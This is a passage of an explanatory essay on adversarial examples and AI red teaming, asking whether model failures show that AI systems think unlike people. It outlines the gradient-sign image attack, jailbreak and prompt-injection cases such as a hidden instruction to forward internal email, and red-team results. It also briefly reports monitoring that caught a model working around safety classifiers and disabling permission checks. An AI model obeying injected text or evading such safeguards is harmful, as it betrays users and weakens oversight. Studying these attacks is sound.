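# What adversarial attacks and red teaming show about whether AI systems think like people

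## Language models, adversarial attacks and red teaming

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built so that an AI model gets it wrong, usually while a person would still get it right. In the best-known example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network built at Google, had labelled the original "panda" with about 58% confidence. It labelled the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. People cannot detect the change at all, as the philosopher Buckner (2020) points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. An ordinary digital photograph stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the change is too small to alter those levels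 and exists only in the finer-grained numbers that the network takes in.

The panda illustrated something researchers already knew. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had reported that hardly perceptible changes could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to the field from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the idea back further, to attacks on spam filters in 2004 and a theoretical paper of 1988. The problem has lasted, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses a panda as its opening example.

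Some writers call AI systems alien in large part because of mistakes like these. To judge that claim, readers need to know roughly what the systems compute and what attackers can see and do.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. GoogLeNet takes in a square of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), or about 150,000 numbers. The first layer multiplies these by weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Each later layer does the same to the results of the layer before it. The last layer produces one score for each of the 1,000 classes GoogLeNet can name, including "panda" and "gibbon".

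A final step turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score for class $i$, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities add up to one, and the label is the class with the largest probability. "99.3% confidence" means that $p$ for "gibbon" was 0.993. The formula doesn't guarantee that the network is right about 99.3% of such pictures. The exponential also turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. With only two classes, a lead of five points is enough for 99.3%.

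The weights come from training. Engineers feed the network labelled photographs and compute a loss, $J$, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The training program then uses calculus to find the gradient, which is how much $J$ would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers $J$. After many passes over a million or so pictures, the network is good at the task.

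Goodfellow and his co-authors turned this procedure round. They left the weights alone and took the gradient with respect to the pixels:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights, and $\eta$ the perturbation, the change added to the input. In one step of calculation, the attack moves every pixel value by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ (0.007 for the panda), up or down, whichever raises the loss. Each change is negligible, but because they all raise the loss, together they change the scores a lot.

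### From predicting text to refusing requests

A language model's final step is the same kind of calculation, with tokens in place of animals. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The first stage of training, called pretraining, uses huge amounts of writing, much of it from the internet. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make the token that came next in the text more probable. Nobody needs to label the text, because it already contains the next token.

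A language model that has only been pretrained continues text. By default, it has no explicit interface for following instructions, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Given the line "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because questions often come in lists.

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by training it further. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), from OpenAI, described the method that others built on. Hired workers wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3, a pretrained model, to imitate those examples. Workers then ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and used its predictions as the reward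 in a further round of training for the first model. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights.

Refusals also come from this later training. Developers reward the model for declining certain requests, so refusal is a learned tendency that can fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test using clearly harmful single requests in seven languages. When the requests were sent alone, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them. The figure was 99.53% in Anthropic's own chat product, where the model also reads a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's text.

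Many products also use separate classifiers outside the model to inspect traffic and block some of it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights and differ only in these safeguards. An attack on a product may therefore succeed or fail because of the classifiers rather than the model. Using the result as evidence about how a model thinks requires finding out which of the two was responsible.

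### Three ways of probing a model

The panda is an example of a computed attack, in which the tester has the model's weights and can calculate which change to the input will do the most damage. Vassilev and colleagues call this white-box access. They acknowledge that it assumes a great deal about the attacker, and say it is mainly useful for testing a system against the worst possible adversary. Only computing power limits how many attempts the tester can make. The method suits images well because pixel values can be changed by amounts as small as 0.007, which isn't possible with words, though researchers have found ways to run similar searches over text. A tester without the target's weights can sometimes compute an attack on a different model and use it on the target, because models often share weaknesses, as Szegedy and his colleagues found in 2013.

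In automated search, the tester's program has access only to the system's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call this black-box access. They use "gray-box" for cases where the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design of the network but not its weights. The program sends an input, scores the reply, changes the input and sends it again. The program is now often a language model. In one of Anthropic's own tests, an attacking model gets 400 calls to the system under attack. It is told when a safeguard has blocked it, and it can rewind the conversation to an earlier point and try something else. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), a larger study by outside researchers, covered 7,826 harmful requests with hundreds of thousands of attempts, and a panel of three judge models voted on every apparent success. Most attacks failed. The successful ones were mainly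 those that adapted to each reply, and fixed disguises almost never worked.

People also write attacks by hand. They usually see only the model's reply, but they can read it, guess why the model refused, and try an approach that no search program was set up to try. They are slower than programs, though. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, sent over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours. People and programs often work together. For example, another contractor, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts, some automated and some manual.

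All of these testers can start over with a model, which no one can do with a person. Each new conversation begins from the same weights, and unless the product keeps a memory, nothing from the failed attempt carries over, though the developer may notice the attempt and close the account. The tester can also take back the last message and send a different one. Even the same message can get a different answer the second time, because the program draws tokens at random from the model's probabilities.

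If a forbidden request gets through one time in a thousand, the chance of at least one success in 400 independent tries is $1 - 0.999^{400}$, or about 33%. If it gets through one time in a hundred, the chance is about 98%. Real tries are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each reply should do better than this. A swindler, by contrast, cannot go back to the same bank clerk as a stranger after each failed try.

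### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. Suppose a library's reading assistant has been trained never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the assistant declines. The reader then jailbreaks it by asking for a book-club quiz with an answer key, and the assistant names the murderer in the key.

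Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads, such as a web page, that the model takes as an instruction. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a page about pancakes, and the owner of the page has slipped in a line telling AI assistants to recommend mustard as a topping. If the summary recommends mustard, the injection has worked. The person at the keyboard did nothing wrong here and may never find out. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in this case the user is the one deceived. (Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly, to include instructions typed by the user, and call the pancake sort "indirect".)

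They attribute many such weaknesses to the fact that instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel. The user's request and the text of a web page arrive as one sequence of tokens, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions and which are only text to read. The potential harm is greater when a model can act as well as write. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an assistant to summarize the inbox, and the assistant reads an email containing a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages.

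### Who does red teaming, and what they report

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses before others exploit them. The term came from military exercises and passed into computer security, where red teamers are "hackers on the payroll", as *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (2025) puts it. AI companies then adopted both the term and the practice. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no consensus on the scope of red teaming, how to structure it or how to assess the results.

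Developers do much of the red teaming themselves, using their own staff and attack programs as well as hired firms, and publish the results when they release a model. These reports tend to compare the new model with the last one. For instance, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and retests Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.

Government institutes get access by arrangement with the companies. In May 2025, according to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts later found a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of another model, GPT-5.5. It was universal in the sense that it worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.

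Academic and independent researchers publish success rates in papers. Hobbyists post screenshots or enter contests. The *'adversarial examples' directory*, a reading list on the essayist Gwern's website, includes 2023 papers on a worldwide prompt-hacking competition and an online prompt-injection game.

Red teamers and developers do not always agree on what counts as a successful attack. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an independent "AI hacker" announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release in June 2026, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real one. Trajectory Labs reported 11 "candidate breaks" of Fable 5.1 from 74 hours of testing. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and judged that one was work its policy allows, six produced no working exploit, and the other four had needed the help of a second, weaker model.

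Red teamers look for faults, so their findings are a selected sample of a system's behaviour. These findings can show that a failure is possible, but they provide very little information about how often it happens when nobody is trying to cause it. Estimating that requires a different kind of record, such as Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in use inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions it covered, the monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or launching helper programs with permission checks switched off.

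Red teams are also selective about what they test. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that current practice covers narrow slices of risk that are easy to measure, fit what regulators ask for, or have already caused public controversy. The results that circulate are narrower still, since few people share a model's sensible answers. Testers also seldom give the same input to a person for comparison, and they could not repeat it 400 times without the person remembering earlier attempts, as they can with a model.

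## What it means to call an AI system alien, and the argument from its failures

People who call AI systems alien may mean that the systems make mistakes people don't make, process information differently, or have different goals. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another, so it matters which one a writer means.

Schneier and Sanders (2025) call AI a "wholly different kind of mistake-maker" in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. A person who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and may well admit to not knowing calculus. By their account, a language model's mistakes turn up almost anywhere, and the model gives wrong answers as confidently as right ones. This claim is about errors, so readers can check it against the model's answers without knowing how the model produced them.

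A claim about processing is harder to check, because the behaviour may look ordinary. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider using language models in place of human participants in social science experiments. They define "alienness" as a tendency to match human behaviour on the surface while operating with mechanisms unlike ours. In one of their examples, personality questionnaires, language models reproduce the broad patterns in people's answers but match them less closely on individual questions, and the correlations between traits are much larger in the models than in people.

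In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose a stronger version of the processing claim. They suggest that a model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers might find such a distinction inside a model, alter it and measure the effect on the output, and still be unable to say what it distinguishes. They acknowledge that whether trained models contain any such distinctions is an empirical question.

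Pierucci and colleagues describe the hypothesis that the network underneath a chatbot's helpful character is an agent with its own inscrutable goals. Such a system could still make ordinary mistakes, and a classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon need not have any goals.

"Alien" has other uses too. OpenAI's chief scientist titled an essay about his company's systems *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). Pierucci and colleagues read him as referring mainly to where these systems come from and to their uneven mix of abilities. Adversarial attacks have little bearing on whether AI systems are alien in that sense.

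### Marr's three levels

"It works differently" is still vague, because a system can work differently at one level of description and not at another. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels in 1982, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, including how the system represents what it works on. The implementation level covers the physical medium.

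Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level it does addition, which is why the total doesn't depend on the order of the items. At the algorithmic level, it might add the digits from right to left and carry, or it might convert the numbers to binary first. At the implementation level, it could be made of gears or transistors.

The same procedure can run in different media. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, gives the example of an algorithm that could be run in Python on a laptop, in C++ on a PC, or by a person sorting index cards by hand. Different procedures can also solve the same problem. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) mentions two standard ways of sorting a list. Mergesort sorts each half and interleaves the halves. Quicksort picks one item, puts smaller items before it and larger items after it,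 and does the same within each group. Both produce the same sorted list, so nobody could tell from the result which procedure a computer had used.

Arithmetic gives a real case with a neural network. On a clock face, 9 + 5 = 2. Most people would add the numbers and take away 12. Researchers looked inside a small network trained on this kind of sum and found it doing trigonometry, which Anthis and colleagues cite as a method that seems bizarre to people. Roughly, it treats the numbers as angles around a circle and combines them with identities such as

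$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

The network's answers would look normal to a teacher marking them. It matches people at the computational level but differs from them at the algorithmic level.

Sometimes AI systems and people give different answers, and the computational level can explain why. Since pretraining rewards a language model for predicting text, Ku and colleagues expect it to do better when the right answer is something people often write. They report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing. A person counting one letter at a time should find 29 no harder than 30.

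The same model can look very human on other tasks. Ku and colleagues also report that GPT-4's probability estimates violate probability theory in much the same pattern as people's. Language models, like people, are more likely to judge an argument valid when its conclusion is believable. So I wouldn't expect a single verdict, alien or human-like, to hold for every task, even at one level.

Linguists disagree about how much a match in behaviour proves. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald answer a critic, Resnik, who imagines aliens that learn to produce language by reading every text ever written. Resnik sees no reason to expect the mechanisms in the aliens' heads to correspond to ours. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, after all, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald expect more convergence than Resnik does, and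 add that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from a shark they could probe. But they agree that two systems can match at the computational level and still differ at the levels below. The argument from failures instead moves from a mismatch in behaviour to a difference in procedure.

### From a Potemkin village to a different kind of mistake-maker

The argument began as a worry about understanding. In the panda paper, released in December 2014 but usually cited as 2015, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. They compared what the classifiers had built to a "Potemkin village", after the sham villages that a Russian minister supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great. The classifiers do well on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can make them fail with inputs that would hardly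 ever occur naturally. The paper's evidence was pairs of pictures like the two pandas.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" points out that much simpler linear classifiers have the same weakness as neural networks. It does not conclude that neural networks are hopeless, and it regards knowing about the flaw as a chance to fix it.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, later compared algorithms to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but had learned to read the questioner's body language. Goodfellow suggested that algorithms, too, often get the right answer for the wrong reason. The Potemkin village comparison implies that there is nothing behind the front, whereas this one implies a real skill, though not the one the audience thinks it is watching.

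In 2020 Buckner wrote that adversarial examples had dampened enthusiasm for neural networks by suggesting that their intelligence was "alien" and "brittle". He took seriously the possibility that networks detect real features of the world that people cannot see. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor, and plumage that looks drab to us may look striking to them. He also considered that the features might be artifacts, like the lens flare in a photograph, which carries information about where the light was but isn't part of the scene. We can't tell from the mislabelled panda which explanation is right.

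Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022) draw a firmer conclusion in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* They present the panda as empirical evidence that networks learn spurious correlations and do not understand what it means to be a panda. They concede that developers can train networks to resist attacks, but argue that a resistant network would still lack understanding, because understanding requires a subject that inwardly grasps a meaning. This makes the attacks nearly irrelevant to their case, since it is hard to see why failing to resist an attack should count much against understanding if resisting it wouldn't count in favour.

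Schneier and Sanders apply the argument to language models, with several reservations. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as rewording a poll question changes people's answers. Some of the most effective jailbreaks resemble the tricks con artists use on people, but others wouldn't fool a person.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, these writers suggest an argument with four steps:

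1. Attacks find inputs on which the model fails and people do not.
2. The way a system fails reveals how it works.
3. So the model works differently from people.
4. The difference is one of kind, and not just of degree.

None of the writers above defends all four steps in this form, and someone could accept the first three and reject the last.

Researchers could refute premise 1 for a given sort of attack by showing people the same inputs and finding that they make the same mistakes. A fair comparison is hard to set up, however. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, notes that human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, whereas a network may receive an image that is equally sharp all over. A person can also call a meaningless pattern meaningless, while a classifier has to pick from a fixed list of labels such as "armadillo" and "crossword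 puzzle". The search for mistakes is uneven as well, since nobody has looked for a person's weak points with hundreds of fresh tries and full access to the brain.

Premise 2 has a respectable history in psychology, where researchers use patterns of error to work out how people think. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) compares adversarial examples to visual illusions, which scientists have used to study how the brain organises perception. The main objection rests on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes competence as the internal knowledge behind an ability, and performance as what a system visibly does when it uses that ability. A system may have the knowledge and still fail because something interferes with its use.

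Firestone gives the example of a baby who drops a toy and seems untroubled about where it will go. This is evidence about motor control rather than about whether babies know that things fall, because babies watching a puppet show, which requires no skill with the hands, stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air. Similarly, premise 2 would be false of a particular failure if the failure disappeared when testers changed how they asked the question or collected the answer, without changing the model's weights. Premise 2 would be false in general if such failures turned out to be typical.

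Premise 3 follows from the first two, provided that "works differently" refers to the algorithmic level. At the implementation level, any computer works differently from a person, so the premise would need no argument. Firestone quotes researchers who saw in machine failures "an astonishing difference in the information processing of humans and machines", which is clearly a claim about procedure. The most direct way to refute premise 3 for a given task would be to show that the model represents a picture as people do and goes through the same steps, and that its odd answers come from limits on what it can see or say. Finding that the model lacks a mechanism that people have would not be enough to confirm the premise, because the task may not require that mechanism. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) examines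 visual reasoning tasks that others had thought required feedback mechanisms, and argues that they might not.

Premise 4 is the most ambitious and the vaguest. A difference of degree is one that developers could close by adding more of what they already use, such as more training pictures or a larger network. The premise would be less plausible if models' errors grew steadily more like people's as developers made such changes, or if people differed from one another as much as they differ from the models. The premise is testable only if its defenders say how they measure the difference between models' errors and people's.

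### Error consistency

Accuracy is a poor measure of how alike two observers are, because two students can both score 80% on an exam and get completely different questions wrong. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used error consistency, which measures how much two observers' errors fall on the same items, beyond the overlap their accuracies alone would produce.

For each item, the observers agree if both are right or both are wrong. Some agreement will happen by luck. If the observers' accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

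$$p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Error consistency, written $\kappa$ (kappa), is the agreement above that level as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

For two observers who are each 80% correct, expected agreement is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. If they in fact agree on 74% of the items, $\kappa$ is $0.06 / 0.32$, or about 0.19. If they agree on 84%, it is $0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5$. With 100 pictures, each observer gets 20 wrong, and the possibilities look like this:

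| Pictures both get wrong | Pictures only one gets wrong | Observed agreement | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 7 | 26 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

In one experiment, ten people and a set of image classifiers sorted the same 1,280 pictures into 16 categories. Each picture combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and people saw it for a fifth of a second. The average $\kappa$ between one person and another was 0.331. The $\kappa$ between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, was 0.068, and it was about the same (0.066) for CORnet-S, which its designers had modelled on the primate visual system. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a $\kappa$ of 0.711 with each other, so these two networks resembled each other far more than people did.

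Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. But with plain black silhouettes, the networks that were better at recognising ordinary photographs also agreed more with people. Line drawings showed no such trend. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) reviewed a wider range of experiments in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* and called networks "promising—but not yet adequate" as models of how people recognise objects at a glance.

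A low $\kappa$ is better evidence that two observers use different strategies than a high $\kappa$ is that they use the same one. Observers who use the same strategy should tend to make the same errors, at least if they face the same constraints, but different strategies can also lead to the same errors, just as Quicksort and Mergesort produce the same sorted list by different methods. $\kappa$ also doesn't distinguish between wrong answers, so a person who takes a blurred cat for a dog and a network that takes it for a chair count as agreeing.

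$\kappa$ is no use on a set of successful attacks. Suppose people get every picture in the set right and the model gets every one wrong. Observed and expected agreement are then both zero, so $\kappa$ is zero whatever strategies the two are using. The attacker chose the pictures because people and the model disagree about them. To find out how alike their errors are in general, researchers need pictures that nobody selected for that reason.

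### Double dissociation

Even if there are many inputs that only machines get wrong, machines may still do what people do, but less well. Ruling this out also requires a set of inputs that only people get wrong. Psychologists call this combination a double dissociation.

The idea comes from the study of brain damage. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook case, in which damage to Broca's area impairs a patient's ability to produce speech and damage to Wernicke's area impairs the ability to understand it. If doctors had seen only patients with damage to Broca's area, they might have supposed that speaking is the harder task and suffers first from any injury. Patients with damage to Wernicke's area rule out that explanation.

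*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof that also applies here. Suppose a single quantity, call it visual ability, determines how well a person or machine does on both sets of pictures, and that having more of it never makes performance on either set worse. Machines do worse than people on the first set, so they must have less visual ability, but they do better on the second, so they must have more. Both can't be true, so no single quantity of that kind explains the results.

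Red teaming provides at most half of what this test requires, because red teamers have no reason to collect inputs that make people fail but don't affect the model.

Even a double dissociation would not prove premise 4. *Fleeting Perceptual Experience and the Possibility of Recalling Without Seeing* reports arguments that dissociations are neither necessary nor sufficient for separate mental processes, and *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that they can arise in networks with no cleanly separable parts. Comparing two whole systems raises a simpler difficulty. Two pupils might do long division by the same method, but one has poor eyesight and gets sums in small print wrong, while the other is hard of hearing and gets sums read aloud wrong. Their errors form a double dissociation even though their method is the same, and large-print books and a louder teacher would remove it.

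## Why tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network

Researchers have proposed several explanations for adversarial examples but have not agreed on one. More than one may be right, since an attack program will use any weakness that lets a small change to the image alter the network's answer.

The explanations matter for premise 3, that the model works differently from people. The difference is deep if a network recognises pandas by patterns that people never use, but it looks more incidental if the network uses much the same features as people and attacks succeed only because of how it adds up or stores those features.

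### Defining an adversarial perturbation

Write a picture as a list of numbers $x$, each between 0 and 1, and call its correct class $c^*$. As Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define it in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, an attack looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\| \leq \epsilon$$

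The condition on the left means the network gives its highest probability to a wrong class. The condition on the right keeps the change small. The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of size, and researchers have to specify which one they are using. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number. With a limit of 8/255 on this norm, the attacker may change every colour value in the picture by up to eight of its 256 levels. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or ordinary straight-line distance.

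Many of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cat and truck. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly under every possible change within the limit. Nobody can check every change, so researchers run strong attack programs and count the pictures that the network still labels correctly. The true figure may be lower, because a better attack might fool the network on more pictures. A standard attack program, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps of the kind that changed the panda's label to gibbon, and brings the total change back within the limit whenever a step takes it past.

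The definition uses the limit $\epsilon$ in place of any reference to human judgment. Researchers often assume, without testing, that a person would still give the right answer when the change is within this limit.

### Many small changes that add up

The oldest of these explanations comes from the panda paper, and a made-up example shows how it works. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of 10,000 inputs by a weight and adding up the results. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker may move each input by 0.01, and moves it up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each move raises the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Together they raise it by

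$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1.0$$

Now suppose that someone moves each input by the same amount but tosses a coin to decide the direction. Most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by only

$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.01$$

A bank clerk who steals a penny from each of 10,000 accounts gets $100. If the clerk instead makes a random one-penny mistake in each account, equally likely to favour the bank or the customer, the total will typically be off by about $1.

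In general, with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the worst change moves the score by $\epsilon m n$, while a random one moves it by roughly $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The worst change therefore moves the score about $\sqrt{n}$ times as far, which is 100 times in this example and nearly 400 times for GoogLeNet, whose input images contain about 150,000 numbers. This is why a network can classify a grainy photograph correctly and still misclassify one altered by a much fainter, calculated pattern.

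Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect in a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong and 99% of attacked ones. The attack changed each pixel's brightness by a quarter of the range from black to white, which people can see, but they can still read the digits easily. The added pattern did not look like any part of a 3 or a 7. The researchers also tested whether training a neural network on all ten digits with random noise added would protect it from attacks. This barely helped, as the network still got 86% to 90% of attacked digits wrong, compared with 89.4% without the noise training.

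The linear explanation also suggests why one attack can fool several models. Classifiers trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights, so a change that lines up with one model's weights will roughly line up with another's. When a neural network and a much simpler linear classifier both got an attacked digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

Neural networks are not linear overall, though. Many consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined at angles. If the linear explanation were complete, a picture and its attacked version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lie on different pieces, and that the network bends more in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks with many small steps work better than attacks with one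 large step. This is hard to reconcile with the linear explanation, because on a truly linear model the first step would already point the right way. Small effects adding up therefore seem to be part of the answer, but they can't be all of it.

Under this explanation, the weakness depends fairly little on whether the network looks at the same things as people. The sum would be the same if each of the 10,000 inputs measured something people also look at, such as the length of a whisker. The explanation also doesn't settle whether people share the weakness.

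### Patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks work by altering patterns that really do help to identify objects. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

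$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps a network classify images correctly, but a tiny change to an image can make the feature misleading. Spelling is a rough equivalent in text. A reader can often tell a British newspaper from an American one by whether it prints "colour" or "color", but changing a few letters would reverse the clue without altering what the articles say.

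To find out whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues took a photograph of, say, a dog and chose another class at random, such as "cat". They changed the photograph slightly so that a trained network labeled it "cat", then relabeled it "cat" themselves. They did the same for the whole training set. To a person, the result looks like ordinary photographs with meaningless labels. The researchers trained a new network on only these photographs and labels, then tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10%.

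In a harder version, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled each class in a fixed way, so that every cat might become a "deer". A network that learned from the visible animals would then call real cats "deer" and get almost everything wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got similar results. Ilyas and colleagues also used a restricted version of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

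| Training pictures | Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Ilyas and colleagues, restricted ImageNet | Crawford and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Attacked, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Attacked, with fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

The attacks must have added something that helps to identify real cats and deer, or the new networks would have had nothing useful to learn. But the changes may have included faint traces of things people can see. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version. This explains the fixed-label result less well, because the visible content of those pictures strongly suggests the wrong class.

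Not every attack uses predictive patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that exploit quirks of a single classifier and reflect nothing about the data. When Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on such examples, accuracy was about chance. After the small rotations, crops and colour shifts that developers routinely apply in training, the attacked network returned to the correct label about 86% of the time, whereas with ordinary attacks it kept the wrong label about 95% of the time.

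Crawford and colleagues estimated how common the quirks are by training four more copies of the network from different random starting weights. If an attack on the original hardly affected the copies, they attributed it to a quirk of the original. With a limit of 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks shifted the copies' answers by less than a tenth of what a real change of class would, compared with only 0.2% with a limit of 8/255. Quirks of one trained copy are weak evidence of how networks in general differ from people, but they seem to matter mainly for the smallest attacks.

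Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how meaningful the predictive patterns are. They used several methods to train networks on pictures containing only non-robust features, and compared each result with what the same method achieved on ordinary pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, training with labels reached 64.5% of its usual accuracy, while a method that learns without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture, reached 7.4%. With robust features, the two methods reached 88.0% and 77.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts for one style of training. This is a reason to doubt that the patterns capture much about cats, but not that ordinary classifiers rely on them, which is all premise 3 requires.

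The patterns may also be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are linked to patterns people recognise.

Of the explanations so far, this one gives the strongest support to premise 3. Networks and people sort the same photographs into the same classes, but partly by different evidence. (Buckner asks whether the networks' evidence is a real property of the objects or an artefact.) The difference arises because training rewards a network for correct labels, and nothing in the loss favours ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon" because people decided which changes should not matter, and nobody put that decision into the training.

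### Adversarial training

Developers can put it in by adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples with correct labels. Instead of making the loss $J$ low only on the training pictures as they are, the program looks for weights $\theta$ that keep it low even after the worst permitted change to each picture:

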